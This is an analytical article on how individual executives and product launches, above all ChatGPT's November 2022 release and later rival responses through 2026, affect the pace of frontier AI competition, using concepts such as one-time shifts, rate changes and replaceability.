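# How individual executives and product launches shape the pace of frontier AI competition

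## What it means to speed up a technology race

Frontier AI competition is the contest among a small group of companies to build and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best current capability. The contest is a race when getting there before a rival brings rewards beyond the value of the model itself, such as customers, investors or a military lead for a government. Journalists, executives and researchers often attribute the pace of this race to one person or product. Such claims are hard to assess without knowing what sped up and what it is being compared with.

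At the end of 2026, the best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as the biggest initial offering in history. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. In June, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three would attend the same G7 summit. Meta under Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also train large models. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. He resigned briefly in the autumn and returned in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

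### From research to launch

A model reaches the public at the end of a long process. Researchers work out methods, often by trying them on small models first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that follow. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with less computing but a lot of labour, alternating between training and tests until it meets their specifications. They then combine it with a chat interface, filters and other tools, and deploy it either internally, for the company's own staff, or externally. Here, "launch" means external deployment, which makes a model or product available to outside users.

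An executive can move a date much more easily at the end of this process than in the middle. A pre-training run needs chips ordered long in advance, a building with enough power, a prepared dataset and a method that the researchers trust at that size. If one of these is missing, an executive cannot supply it by next month just by ordering it. A finished model still needs testing, integration and enough servers for its customers, but an executive can shorten or lengthen the testing, start with a few customers, or wait. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its launch, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models in-house. In principle, OpenAI could have launched earlier in those six months with less preparation, but it could not have launched before training ended.

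Postponing a training run is easier than bringing one forward. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The Business Times first called this a delay to the "release" of a model and only later in its report described it as a delay to pre-training. Delaying pre-training tends to push back every later step, but if only the release is delayed, the company already has a finished model that staff can use to help build the next one.

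Launch dates are only the visible part of what executives decide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI companies, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which made the release inevitable. A study of launches alone will miss most of those decisions.

### Three meanings of pace

"Pace" can mean how fast capability grows, how often companies release products, or how quickly they commit money and equipment. People switch between these meanings, and the measures for each are flawed in different ways.

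One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that a single benchmark is not enough for long because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. When several models have results on the same set of benchmarks, Epoch can estimate which benchmarks are harder, and models that do better on the harder ones get a higher index value. Epoch also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which converts an index value into an expected score on that benchmark. The scale is a convention. In replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the institute's staff said they set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5,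 at a medium setting, gets 150.

Epoch concedes that a value on its own is "an abstract number". It has no human baseline, and ten points at one end of the scale need not be worth as much to a user as ten points at the other. A worse problem for judging who speeds up the race is that outsiders can usually test and date only what a company has shown them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the nonprofit METR plots the length of task each AI model can complete against the date the model was first publicly announced. Changes in the wait between finishing a model and announcing it distort such a trend, though a constant wait does not. If a developer cuts the wait from six months to nothing over two years, the public sees two and a half years' worth of progress in two years, and capability that rises 10 points a year appears to rise 12.5.

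Published scores can also understate what companies' models can do. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. If those who expected companies to keep these models internal are right, published scores will fall further behind what the companies have.

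The interval between launches is a simpler measure, and anyone can check it. But it counts a minor update as much as a major model, and one model can have several launch dates, so a researcher who wants a short or long interval can often choose a date that gives one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, recommends recording four dates: when the model is announced, when hosted access opens, when the weights become available, and when a given user can run it. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, but the weights followed eleven days later, and the company recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them.

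Finally, capital spending measures resources, meaning what companies pay for data centres, chips and the power to run them. A headline total often mixes money spent with money promised. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead. A chief executive can raise this kind of pace by signing a contract years before the chips arrive. Nobody can tell from the dollar figure how much capability those chips will provide.

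Launching a product three months early speeds up releases but may not improve the underlying AI capabilities. The launch might also scare a rival into ordering more chips, which would raise spending immediately and speed up capability gains perhaps two years later.

### Faster than what?

For the purpose of assigning responsibility, acceleration is the difference between the actual pace and the pace that would have occurred without a given decision or launch. The second pace is counterfactual, so researchers can't observe it and have to estimate it from evidence about what other people were doing and planning.

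Comparing one year with the next can show that development has sped up, but not why. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself, and a different chief executive might well have used that help in the same way.

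Delays raise the same difficulty. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the announced delay would have done little to slow development. The commenter had no evidence for this, but it is the right question, since the delay slows development by the full six weeks only if pre-training would otherwise have begun in November.

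An event can accelerate a technology in one of two ways. It can cause a one-time shift, which brings a date forward once and leaves later growth unchanged, or a change of rate, which makes growth itself faster, so that the effect increases with time. The philosopher Toby Ord draws this distinction for the whole future of humanity in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he calls the two "advancement" and "speed-up", but it applies to anything that can be plotted against time. If v(t) is the default level at time t, a one-time shift by δ gives v(t + δ), which is the same curve moved to the left, and a change of rate by a factor γ gives v(γt), which is the same curve compressed horizontally.

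An event can speed up a technology race by moving progress forward once or by raising the rate of progress. In an invented example, a capability index stands at 100 and rises 10 points a year. One event brings all progress forward by three months, while another raises the growth rate to 15 points a year and keeps it there. After two years, the first event has put the index 2.5 points above where it would otherwise have been, and the second has put it 10 points above.

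| Time after the event | Index without the event | Progress brought forward three months | Growth raised to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 105 | 107.5 | 107.5 |
| 1 year | 110 | 112.5 | 115 |
| 2 years | 120 | 122.5 | 130 |
| 4 years | 140 | 142.5 | 160 |

The one-time shift adds 2.5 points to the index after six months and the same amount after four years. The change of rate also adds 2.5 points after six months, but after four years it adds 20, or two years of ordinary progress. Someone who looks at the index six months after a dramatic launch therefore cannot tell which has happened. A burst of faster growth doesn't settle the question either. If growth runs at 15 points a year for six months and then returns to 10, the lasting gain is 2.5 points, which makes the burst a one-time shift.

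For quantities that grow by a percentage, the gap in time is a safer test than the gap in size for whether an event changed the growth rate. If a company's capital spending doubles every year, a three-month head start leaves it about 19 per cent higher at every later date, so the gap in dollars keeps widening even though the growth rate is the same. If one path stays three months ahead of the other, the event was a one-time shift, but if the lead lengthens, the rate changed.

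### Structural forces and replaceability

The main reason to doubt that one person or launch can change the rate is that much of AI progress is driven by structural forces, which do not depend on who holds a post. Cheaper computing puts a training run of a given size within reach of more companies each year, and published research spreads the methods. Investors who have paid for data centres want a return on them. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. Amodei calls for a slower pace but rejects a stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. Their argument from incentives makes structural pressure plausible but does not measure how much of the pace would survive a change of leader.

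An individual's effect on the pace of a race depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time. Replaceability can turn an apparent change of rate into a one-time shift. Suppose a launch raises growth in the invented index from 10 to 15 points a year by drawing money and staff into the field, but a rival would have launched something with the same effect six months later. Without the first launch, the index would have grown at 10 points a year for six months and at 15 from then on. The launch therefore adds only 2.5 points in total, or two months of progress at the new rate, even though it did set off the faster growth.

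Ord argues that, throughout history, anyone who causes a speed-up that was going to happen anyway has only brought it forward. He thinks this probably holds for agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. But the phonetic alphabet arose only once, and scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all had it not begun as it did. So high replaceability is common but not universal, and each case needs its own evidence.

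Saying that a launch started a race is different from saying that it moved the race forward by some months. Looking back on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Quartz (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally started an arms race". Taken literally, this means that if OpenAI had held back, there would have been no such race, or none for a long time. Supporting that claim would require showing that rivals were not already building comparable products, and that cheaper chips, published methods and available money would not soon have led someone else to launch one. A single rival with a working product and a plan to sell it would be enough to refute the claim, but would be good evidence that the launch moved the race forward. Supporting this more modest claim requires knowing how far along rivals were, when they meant to launch, and what held them back.

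How quickly rivals catch up after a launch is weaker evidence of how quickly they would have advanced without it, because the launch itself may have helped them. The same Quartz article remarks that competitors can match a breakthrough in months, but they may do so partly by learning from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This is a cheap way to gain capability, but the teacher must already exist. Even a rival that copies nothing learns from a launch that the product is possible and that customers want it. Prototypes, chip orders and launch plans that predate the launch are better evidence of what would have happened without it, because the launch could not have influenced them.

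## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a website where anyone could chat with one of its language models. More than a million people tried it within five days, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). Its model belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, which had already been out for months. The launch therefore showed the public what such models could do without making them much more capable.

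The release of ChatGPT is the standard example of one company, or one chief executive, speeding up the whole field. Many of the people involved have since described how OpenAI decided to release it. Their accounts conflict in places, but they make it possible to check the claim against dates.

### Unreleased chatbots in 2022

OpenAI was one of at least three companies with an unreleased chatbot that year. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of launching it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Google had LaMDA, a conversational model that became briefly famous when a Google engineer said it was sentient.

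OpenAI had two chat projects, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in June 2026. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Kahn traces the chat interface to early 2022, when a team wanted to make OpenAI's models better at doing what users asked. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conversation suited this method because people's replies provide constant feedback on the answers. But the first testers were lukewarm and unsure what they were supposed to talk about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but found it lacked the data to train them.

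*Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the executive who runs the product, describes a volunteer team that grew out of a hackathon. The team spent a couple of months on prototypes such as meeting bots and coding tools. People who tried each prototype kept using it for everything else the model could do, so the team concluded that it should release something open-ended.

By then OpenAI also had a much better model. It finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and the original plan was to launch a chatbot with it. The Indian Express's sources say officials at one point considered March 2023 for the joint launch, while Altman remembers expecting GPT-4 in January. Staff who had grown used to GPT-4 no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, and many of them feared that a chatbot built on the older model would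 impress nobody.

### From the rumour to the launch

In mid-November, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. He told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person who spoke to Reuters remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

Altman's colleagues were divided over whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting on the question some weeks before the launch, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. OpenAI had a limited number of chips and largely saw itself as a supplier of tools to developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it". By his own account, some people wanted to launch with GPT-3.5 but most did not, and he settled the matter by saying "Let's do it".

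Altman recalls being away around Thanksgiving (24 November) and returning to find the team ready to launch within a day or so under the name "Chat with GPT 3.5". He rejected the name, and they quickly agreed on ChatGPT. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a company podcast published in July 2025 that Ilya Sutskever, then the lead scientist, asked the model ten hard questions on the night of 29 November and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said the company was still deciding that night whether to launch. Turley said on the same podcast that they launched without chat history, although they thought people would probably want it, and that it was the first thing users requested.

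OpenAI managers told staff not to present ChatGPT as a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a digest of an article written for the chatbot's third anniversary. Altman publicly announced it as an early demo. At the Christmas party some weeks later, he predicted that the excitement would die down. He does not seem to have expected the release to transform the industry.

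The witnesses disagree about when he made the decision. Altman thinks it was shortly after Thanksgiving, which would leave less than a week to prepare, but he was visibly unsure and may have been remembering the launch itself. Lightcap's meeting "weeks before" fits better with the mid-November order, so that date is more likely.

### Why OpenAI launched in November

The Indian Express attributes the release to fear of Anthropic, and Briefly also reports that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. But according to the journalist Karen Hao, Anthropic was not planning an imminent release. Anthropic's statement that it was keeping Claude for research supports her account. Both accounts can be correct, since a rumour can be right about a project and wrong about its launch date. If they are, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that was not imminent, much as Allied scientists in the Second World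 War hurried to beat a German atomic bomb that was nowhere near completion.

Altman explains the launch to Stratechery without mentioning Anthropic. He says he had begun to worry that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would feel to outsiders as if a machine had passed the Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. He preferred to introduce the interface first, with a weaker model, and he wanted it out before the holidays because he expected GPT-4 in January.

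Others at OpenAI gave a third account soon after the release. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the company had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on specialised alternatives. It reversed that decision in November because those alternatives had failed to catch on internally and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had made AI suddenly popular. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release to Kahn as close to a last resort. Kahn also noted that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that a cynic might connect the release to the fundraising, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

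Most of these explanations are compatible. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI went back to a general one, and Altman's worry about GPT-4 explains why he was willing to use a model that his staff found unimpressive. Neither explains why OpenAI did it in two weeks, but the rumour could, and so could the holidays, which Turley called a "natural forcing function". The sources who stress the rumour are anonymous and spoke more than three years later, while Altman has an obvious motive for leaving a rival out of the story.

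The rumour's effect depends on what Altman would have done without it. If he already wanted to launch before the holidays, the rumour might have brought the date forward by only two or three weeks, but a launch that missed the holidays might have been delayed much longer. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host and a former OpenAI employee, recalled that releases that slipped past a certain point in November usually didn't come out until February, although Turley thought OpenAI was more flexible.

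The evidence that Altman influenced the release is better than the evidence that the rumour did. Altman, Lightcap and Brockman all say that OpenAI's leadership doubted the product, and Altman and Lightcap both say that Altman pushed for it. A chief executive who went along with the majority would probably have kept to the plan to launch with GPT-4.

### How Google and Microsoft responded

Google's search business was the most exposed to a product that answers questions directly. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that the company's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had redirected many teams. According to Li's summary of the report, *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products by a conference expected in May. Google also planned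 to offer LaMDA's chat technology to other companies. It remained worried about accuracy, bias and toxic language, and considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users.

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard. Google gave it first to "trusted testers" and promised a public release within weeks (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). The public got access on 21 March. In these first months, the code red changed what Google's staff worked on and when the company released a chatbot, but Bard ran on LaMDA, so the technology was largely what Google already had.

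Microsoft's first move was to announce an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI in the last full week of January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. The launch may well have made the deal larger or quicker, but it cannot have been the only cause. Microsoft had been working with OpenAI since 2016, had announced a $1 billion investment in 2019, and had later put in another $2 billion without disclosing it, as Kahn reported. OpenAI was also already raising money when it launched ChatGPT. The effect on other investors is easier to see. Kahn described venture capital firms scrambling to buy shares from OpenAI's employees and founders, in a sale where demand far exceeded supply.

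On 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Altman confirmed to Stratechery that it ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released under its own name five weeks later. Microsoft's chatbot therefore used a better model than ChatGPT did. Someone at Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The test suggests that Microsoft was working towards its own GPT-4 product and did not need ChatGPT for the idea, though ChatGPT may have affected the timing of the launch.

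### If OpenAI had waited

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its chatbot in March as planned, Altman's decision brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. If GPT-4 would have been ready in January, as he expected, the gain was only one or two months.

ChatGPT could have delayed GPT-4, which makes it harder to choose between these baselines. Turley remembers that after the launch OpenAI ran out of chips and database connections and the site was constantly down. Altman describes the following six months as a frantic effort to build a company around the product. If that work pushed GPT-4 from January to March, March is the wrong date for the world in which OpenAI waited. This is a guess, and GPT-4 could also have slipped for unrelated reasons, but the possibility makes three and a half months look more like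 an upper estimate than a central one.

Other companies' products give a rough idea of who else might have been first.

| Product | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chatbot with GPT-4, on Altman's expectation | January 2023 | 32 to 62 |
| Microsoft's new Bing, with GPT-4 | 7 February 2023 | 69 |
| OpenAI's chatbot with GPT-4, on the March plan | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| Google's Bard, open to the public | 21 March 2023 | 111 |

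The Bing and Bard chatbots both came after ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Google could have been slower to release them without it. Google almost certainly would have been. Pichai later told a technology conference that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He also said that the model still had technical problems and that Google faced a greater risk to its reputation than OpenAI did.

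Google's head is right that the company had a working model, since LaMDA existed before ChatGPT, but he has an interest in saying that Google was close behind. Google took 111 days after ChatGPT's release to offer a chatbot to the general public, even with a code red, reassigned teams and a competitor drawing attention away from it. Without that pressure, and with the same worries about accuracy, Google seems unlikely to have launched before the spring of 2023. Its May conference would have been a natural occasion, but it quite possibly would have waited much longer.

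Anthropic is an even weaker candidate. It said in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By that reasoning, it would have kept waiting until someone else launched. Anthropic was young and needed money, so it might have abandoned the policy, but there is no known launch plan from 2022.

So the most likely replacement for ChatGPT was another OpenAI product, or a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's model. This limits how much Altman's decision in November can have changed, because OpenAI already planned to release a chatbot and had finished the model for it. The company was harder to replace than the decision. If OpenAI had never launched a chatbot and had refused to let Microsoft launch one, the public might have waited for one from Google until the middle of 2023 or later.

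Altman thinks ChatGPT would have spread even faster if it had been based on GPT-4, and he told Stratechery that lower demand for the weaker model helped the company cope. A later launch would have given rivals about three more months before they faced the shock of a better product, and that shock would have been bigger. Google might then have reacted more strongly than it did in December, which would have made up for some of the delay.

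All this fits a one-time shift of between a few weeks and three and a half months. The early start also gave OpenAI feedback from a huge number of users, which could in principle have raised the rate of progress. Chen calls such feedback one of the main ways the company improves its models. But a GPT-4 chatbot would have collected the same kind of feedback once it launched. Quartz's stronger claim that OpenAI "started" the race is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google and Anthropic each already had a model and OpenAI was already planning a launch.

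### Whether holding Claude back bought time

Anthropic had given up the chance to launch first. It wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating what its best models can do. It also warned that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust.

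CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treats this restraint as a costly signal. CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University, and Toner was then also on OpenAI's board. A costly signal is a statement or action that will cost the sender something if the sender fails to live up to it, which gives others a reason to believe it. CSET lists four ways to create such a cost:

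- a sender can tie its own hands with a public commitment;
- it can sink money into something at the start;
- it can accept costs that fall due later, which the paper calls installment costs;
- it can pay up front for something that may earn the cost back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

The paper classifies Claude's delayed release as an installment cost. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off.

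The delay hurt Anthropic, which spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. But how convincing a signal is depends on how much people think the company is giving up at the time, and in 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be so valuable. OpenAI's own testers had been lukewarm about one. An outsider who learned that Anthropic was holding back Claude could reasonably have thought that it was giving up very little.

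The outsider might also have thought that Claude wasn't ready. Google was holding back LaMDA in the same months because Pichai was concerned about technical flaws and Google's reputation. To an outsider, a company that waits out of concern for the world looks much like one that waits because its product is unfinished. CSET itself warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may see the costs differently from governments or firms elsewhere.

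In this case the most important rival seems to have received almost the opposite message. In November 2022 Altman heard a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and he responded by speeding up. Anthropic set out its reasons in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic probably slowed the race by holding Claude back rather than releasing it as soon as it was trained. An immediate launch might have given the public a capable chatbot six to eight months before ChatGPT, and Google's code red might have come in the summer of 2022. Six to eight months is therefore the longest the delay can have slowed the race. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because a newly trained model still needs testing and servers, and because a launch by a little-known company might have drawn little reaction.

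If Anthropic had never trained Claude in 2022, OpenAI would have had no project to hear about, and Altman might have kept to his original schedule. Claude's existence could therefore have brought ChatGPT's release forward by up to three and a half months, even though nobody outside Anthropic could use it. Anthropic argues that it needs models near the frontier because some safety problems only appear in them. If so, a few months' acceleration may be one of the downsides of that research.

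Anthropic later caught up. When it announced in March 2023 that it was deploying Claude, a reader in the forum discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* inferred from the wording that the model was still slightly ahead of anything public. The reader had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the field without leading it, to avoid speeding up the race, and doubted that this would work. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a later critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that the company then launched Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. People who spoke with the company in those years disagree about whether it ever promised to release only second-best models.

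Anthropic might have done better than stay silent in 2022 if it had publicly promised not to be the first to launch a chatbot. The promise would have tied its hands, in CSET's sense, and a rumour about Claude would have given Altman less reason to hurry. Altman might not have believed the promise, and it would have revealed to every competitor that Anthropic had something worth launching. But OpenAI heard about the project anyway, through a rumour that left out Anthropic's intention to wait.

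## How rival companies respond to a launch

All Altman could learn from the rumour about Claude in November 2022 was that a rival had a project. Competitors can learn much more from a launch, because they can test the product, see whether customers buy it and watch where investors put their money. They may respond by changing what they research, what they sell, whom they hire or when they release the models they already have. They can move a release date within days, but turning new money into a better model can take years.

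### Learning that a method works

A launch can settle a technical question that would have been expensive for a rival to answer. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Around the end of that year, Amodei moved researchers at Anthropic onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success, according to three people cited by The Indian Express. Anthropic launched its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025.

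Anthropic's release came 165 days after o1-preview, and perhaps two to five months after Amodei's decision. Anthropic could move fast partly because developers can add much of this ability in post-training, so it probably didn't have to wait for a new pre-training run. DeepSeek was even faster, releasing its R1 model 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 135.8 for o1-preview. According to testimony, OpenAI's success prompted Anthropic's change, but the dates alone don't show whether DeepSeek was imitating OpenAI or had already started the work. If R1 would have appeared in January 2025 anyway, Anthropic would have had its proof then, and o1-preview brought Amodei's decision forward by a few months at most.

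The reasoning method itself mattered a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But Anthropic's change of direction did not directly raise the best score, because OpenAI was already raising it with its own reasoning models and no Anthropic model took first place again until June 2026 at the earliest. Anthropic's response kept a second company close behind the leader, which sped up the frontier only if OpenAI would otherwise have slowed down.

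Competitors can see what a new method achieves more easily than how it works, and some lack the chips to use it. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. These lags might have been longer if competitors couldn't learn from the leaders' launches.

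### Learning what customers will pay for

Rivals may know how to build a product without knowing that it will sell. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions. OpenAI already knew such a tool was possible. It had a coding product called Codex in 2021 but paused it after ChatGPT became popular, according to AgentLab's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, a summary of a WIRED article based on more than 30 interviews. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of a TIME cover story, reports Greg Brockman's claim that OpenAI's models always led on coding benchmarks. But the company had paid too little attention to how programmers work, such as whether the tool could resume an interrupted task or handle a large collection of files.

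Altman had bet on ChatGPT subscriptions. Claude Code's success showed there was more money in selling to software developers and their employers, according to 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. By March 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for Codex, according to AgentLab.

OpenAI then moved resources to Codex. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company cancelled its video generator, Sora, in late March. The Next Web reports that the closure ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, and that OpenAI also halted a science project. In July, OpenAI's business revenue exceeded its consumer revenue for the first time, according to 爱范儿. OpenAI therefore took about three to five months to redirect its resources, and the change took a few more months to show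 in its revenue. Many developers have since switched from Claude Code to Codex. They told Palazzolo, for *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback*, that Codex had become better at long and complex tasks.

OpenAI has given other reasons for the shift. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had become convinced that text models would lead all the way to human-level AI. He has also said that OpenAI lacked the computing power to support even a personal assistant and Codex together. The shortage explains why OpenAI had to cut something, and his faith in text models explains why it cut video. But Claude Code's revenue explains better than either why coding got the chips. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that Altman told TIME "we clearly had some missteps as a company", including in product direction.

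OpenAI was already competing in coding before the Claude Code update. It released a coding model, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025, and by mid-March 2026 Codex had two million weekly users, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Anthropic's success therefore affected how much OpenAI put into coding more than whether it competed there.

Much of this response consisted of moving chips from Sora to Codex, and OpenAI could not quickly get many more. Coding tools improved faster but video tools improved more slowly, so the case is weak evidence that AI as a whole sped up. According to 爱范儿, ChatGPT's popularity also left OpenAI fixated on entertaining consumer products, which took resources away from coding. In that respect, the launch of ChatGPT slowed OpenAI down and gave Anthropic an opening.

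### Money and staff

Share prices react to a launch within days. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang measured how investors revalued companies after ChatGPT's release. They estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' tasks. Of 19,265 tasks, 14 per cent were directly exposed, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The economists then tracked a portfolio that held shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed. It earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after the release. The paper's revised version of March 2024 put the return at 0.44 per cent a day, or about 4.5 per cent over ten trading days.

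Investors reacted quickly to ChatGPT, but their reaction is weak evidence of pressure on rival developers. As Eisfeldt and colleagues make clear in slides from 2025, the study concerns companies that might use AI to do their work. The effect is separate from any gain to companies that sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no share price at the time. UCLA Anderson Review notes that investors at first saw Google's parent, Alphabet, as a potential loser, but its shares later rose with those of the other large technology companies. Such pressure from investors may fade before a company funds even one more data centre in response.

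Developers that depend on investors' money are more exposed to a rival's launch. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion in late 2025, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). 凤凰网科技 reports that by the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's main investors were privately worried that it was spending too much for its rate of growth, and others were hedging by investing in Anthropic too. Google can pay for AI out of its existing revenue, so a rival's launch threatens its funding much less.

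Anthropic's and OpenAI's moves to go public show how hard it is to trace such pressure. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. According to The Indian Express, Altman had clashed with Sarah Friar, his chief financial officer, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements so quickly. But OpenAI had already told some investors that it might go public as early as September, so Anthropic's announcement probably had more effect on when OpenAI filed than on whether it filed.

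Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that no outsider could get from using a product. They also weaken the company they leave, so the field gains less than the new employer does. Vesti.bg's *Защо Google предизвика "код червено" в OpenAI*, which also relays reporting from the Wall Street Journal, says Google won back several experts who had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldman reports that by the end of 2025 dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief founded. Neither account ties a departure to a particular launch, and recruiting campaigns and new companies have other causes.

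The results came slowly and fell short of the frontier. Meta's best model trailed the leader on Epoch AI's index by about 12 points in April 2025 and by 6 points a year later. Meta's new staff, money and chips may each have helped narrow the gap. The better of the two models that Thinking Machines launched in July 2026 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier.

### Releasing sooner

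The quickest response is to release something that is nearly ready. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman told staff he was declaring a "code red" for ChatGPT. According to Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, this is the highest of OpenAI's three levels of urgency, and ChatGPT was already at the second highest, "code orange". Altman put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. He encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT, and those responsible for improving it were to hold a daily call. He called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot, according to one person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

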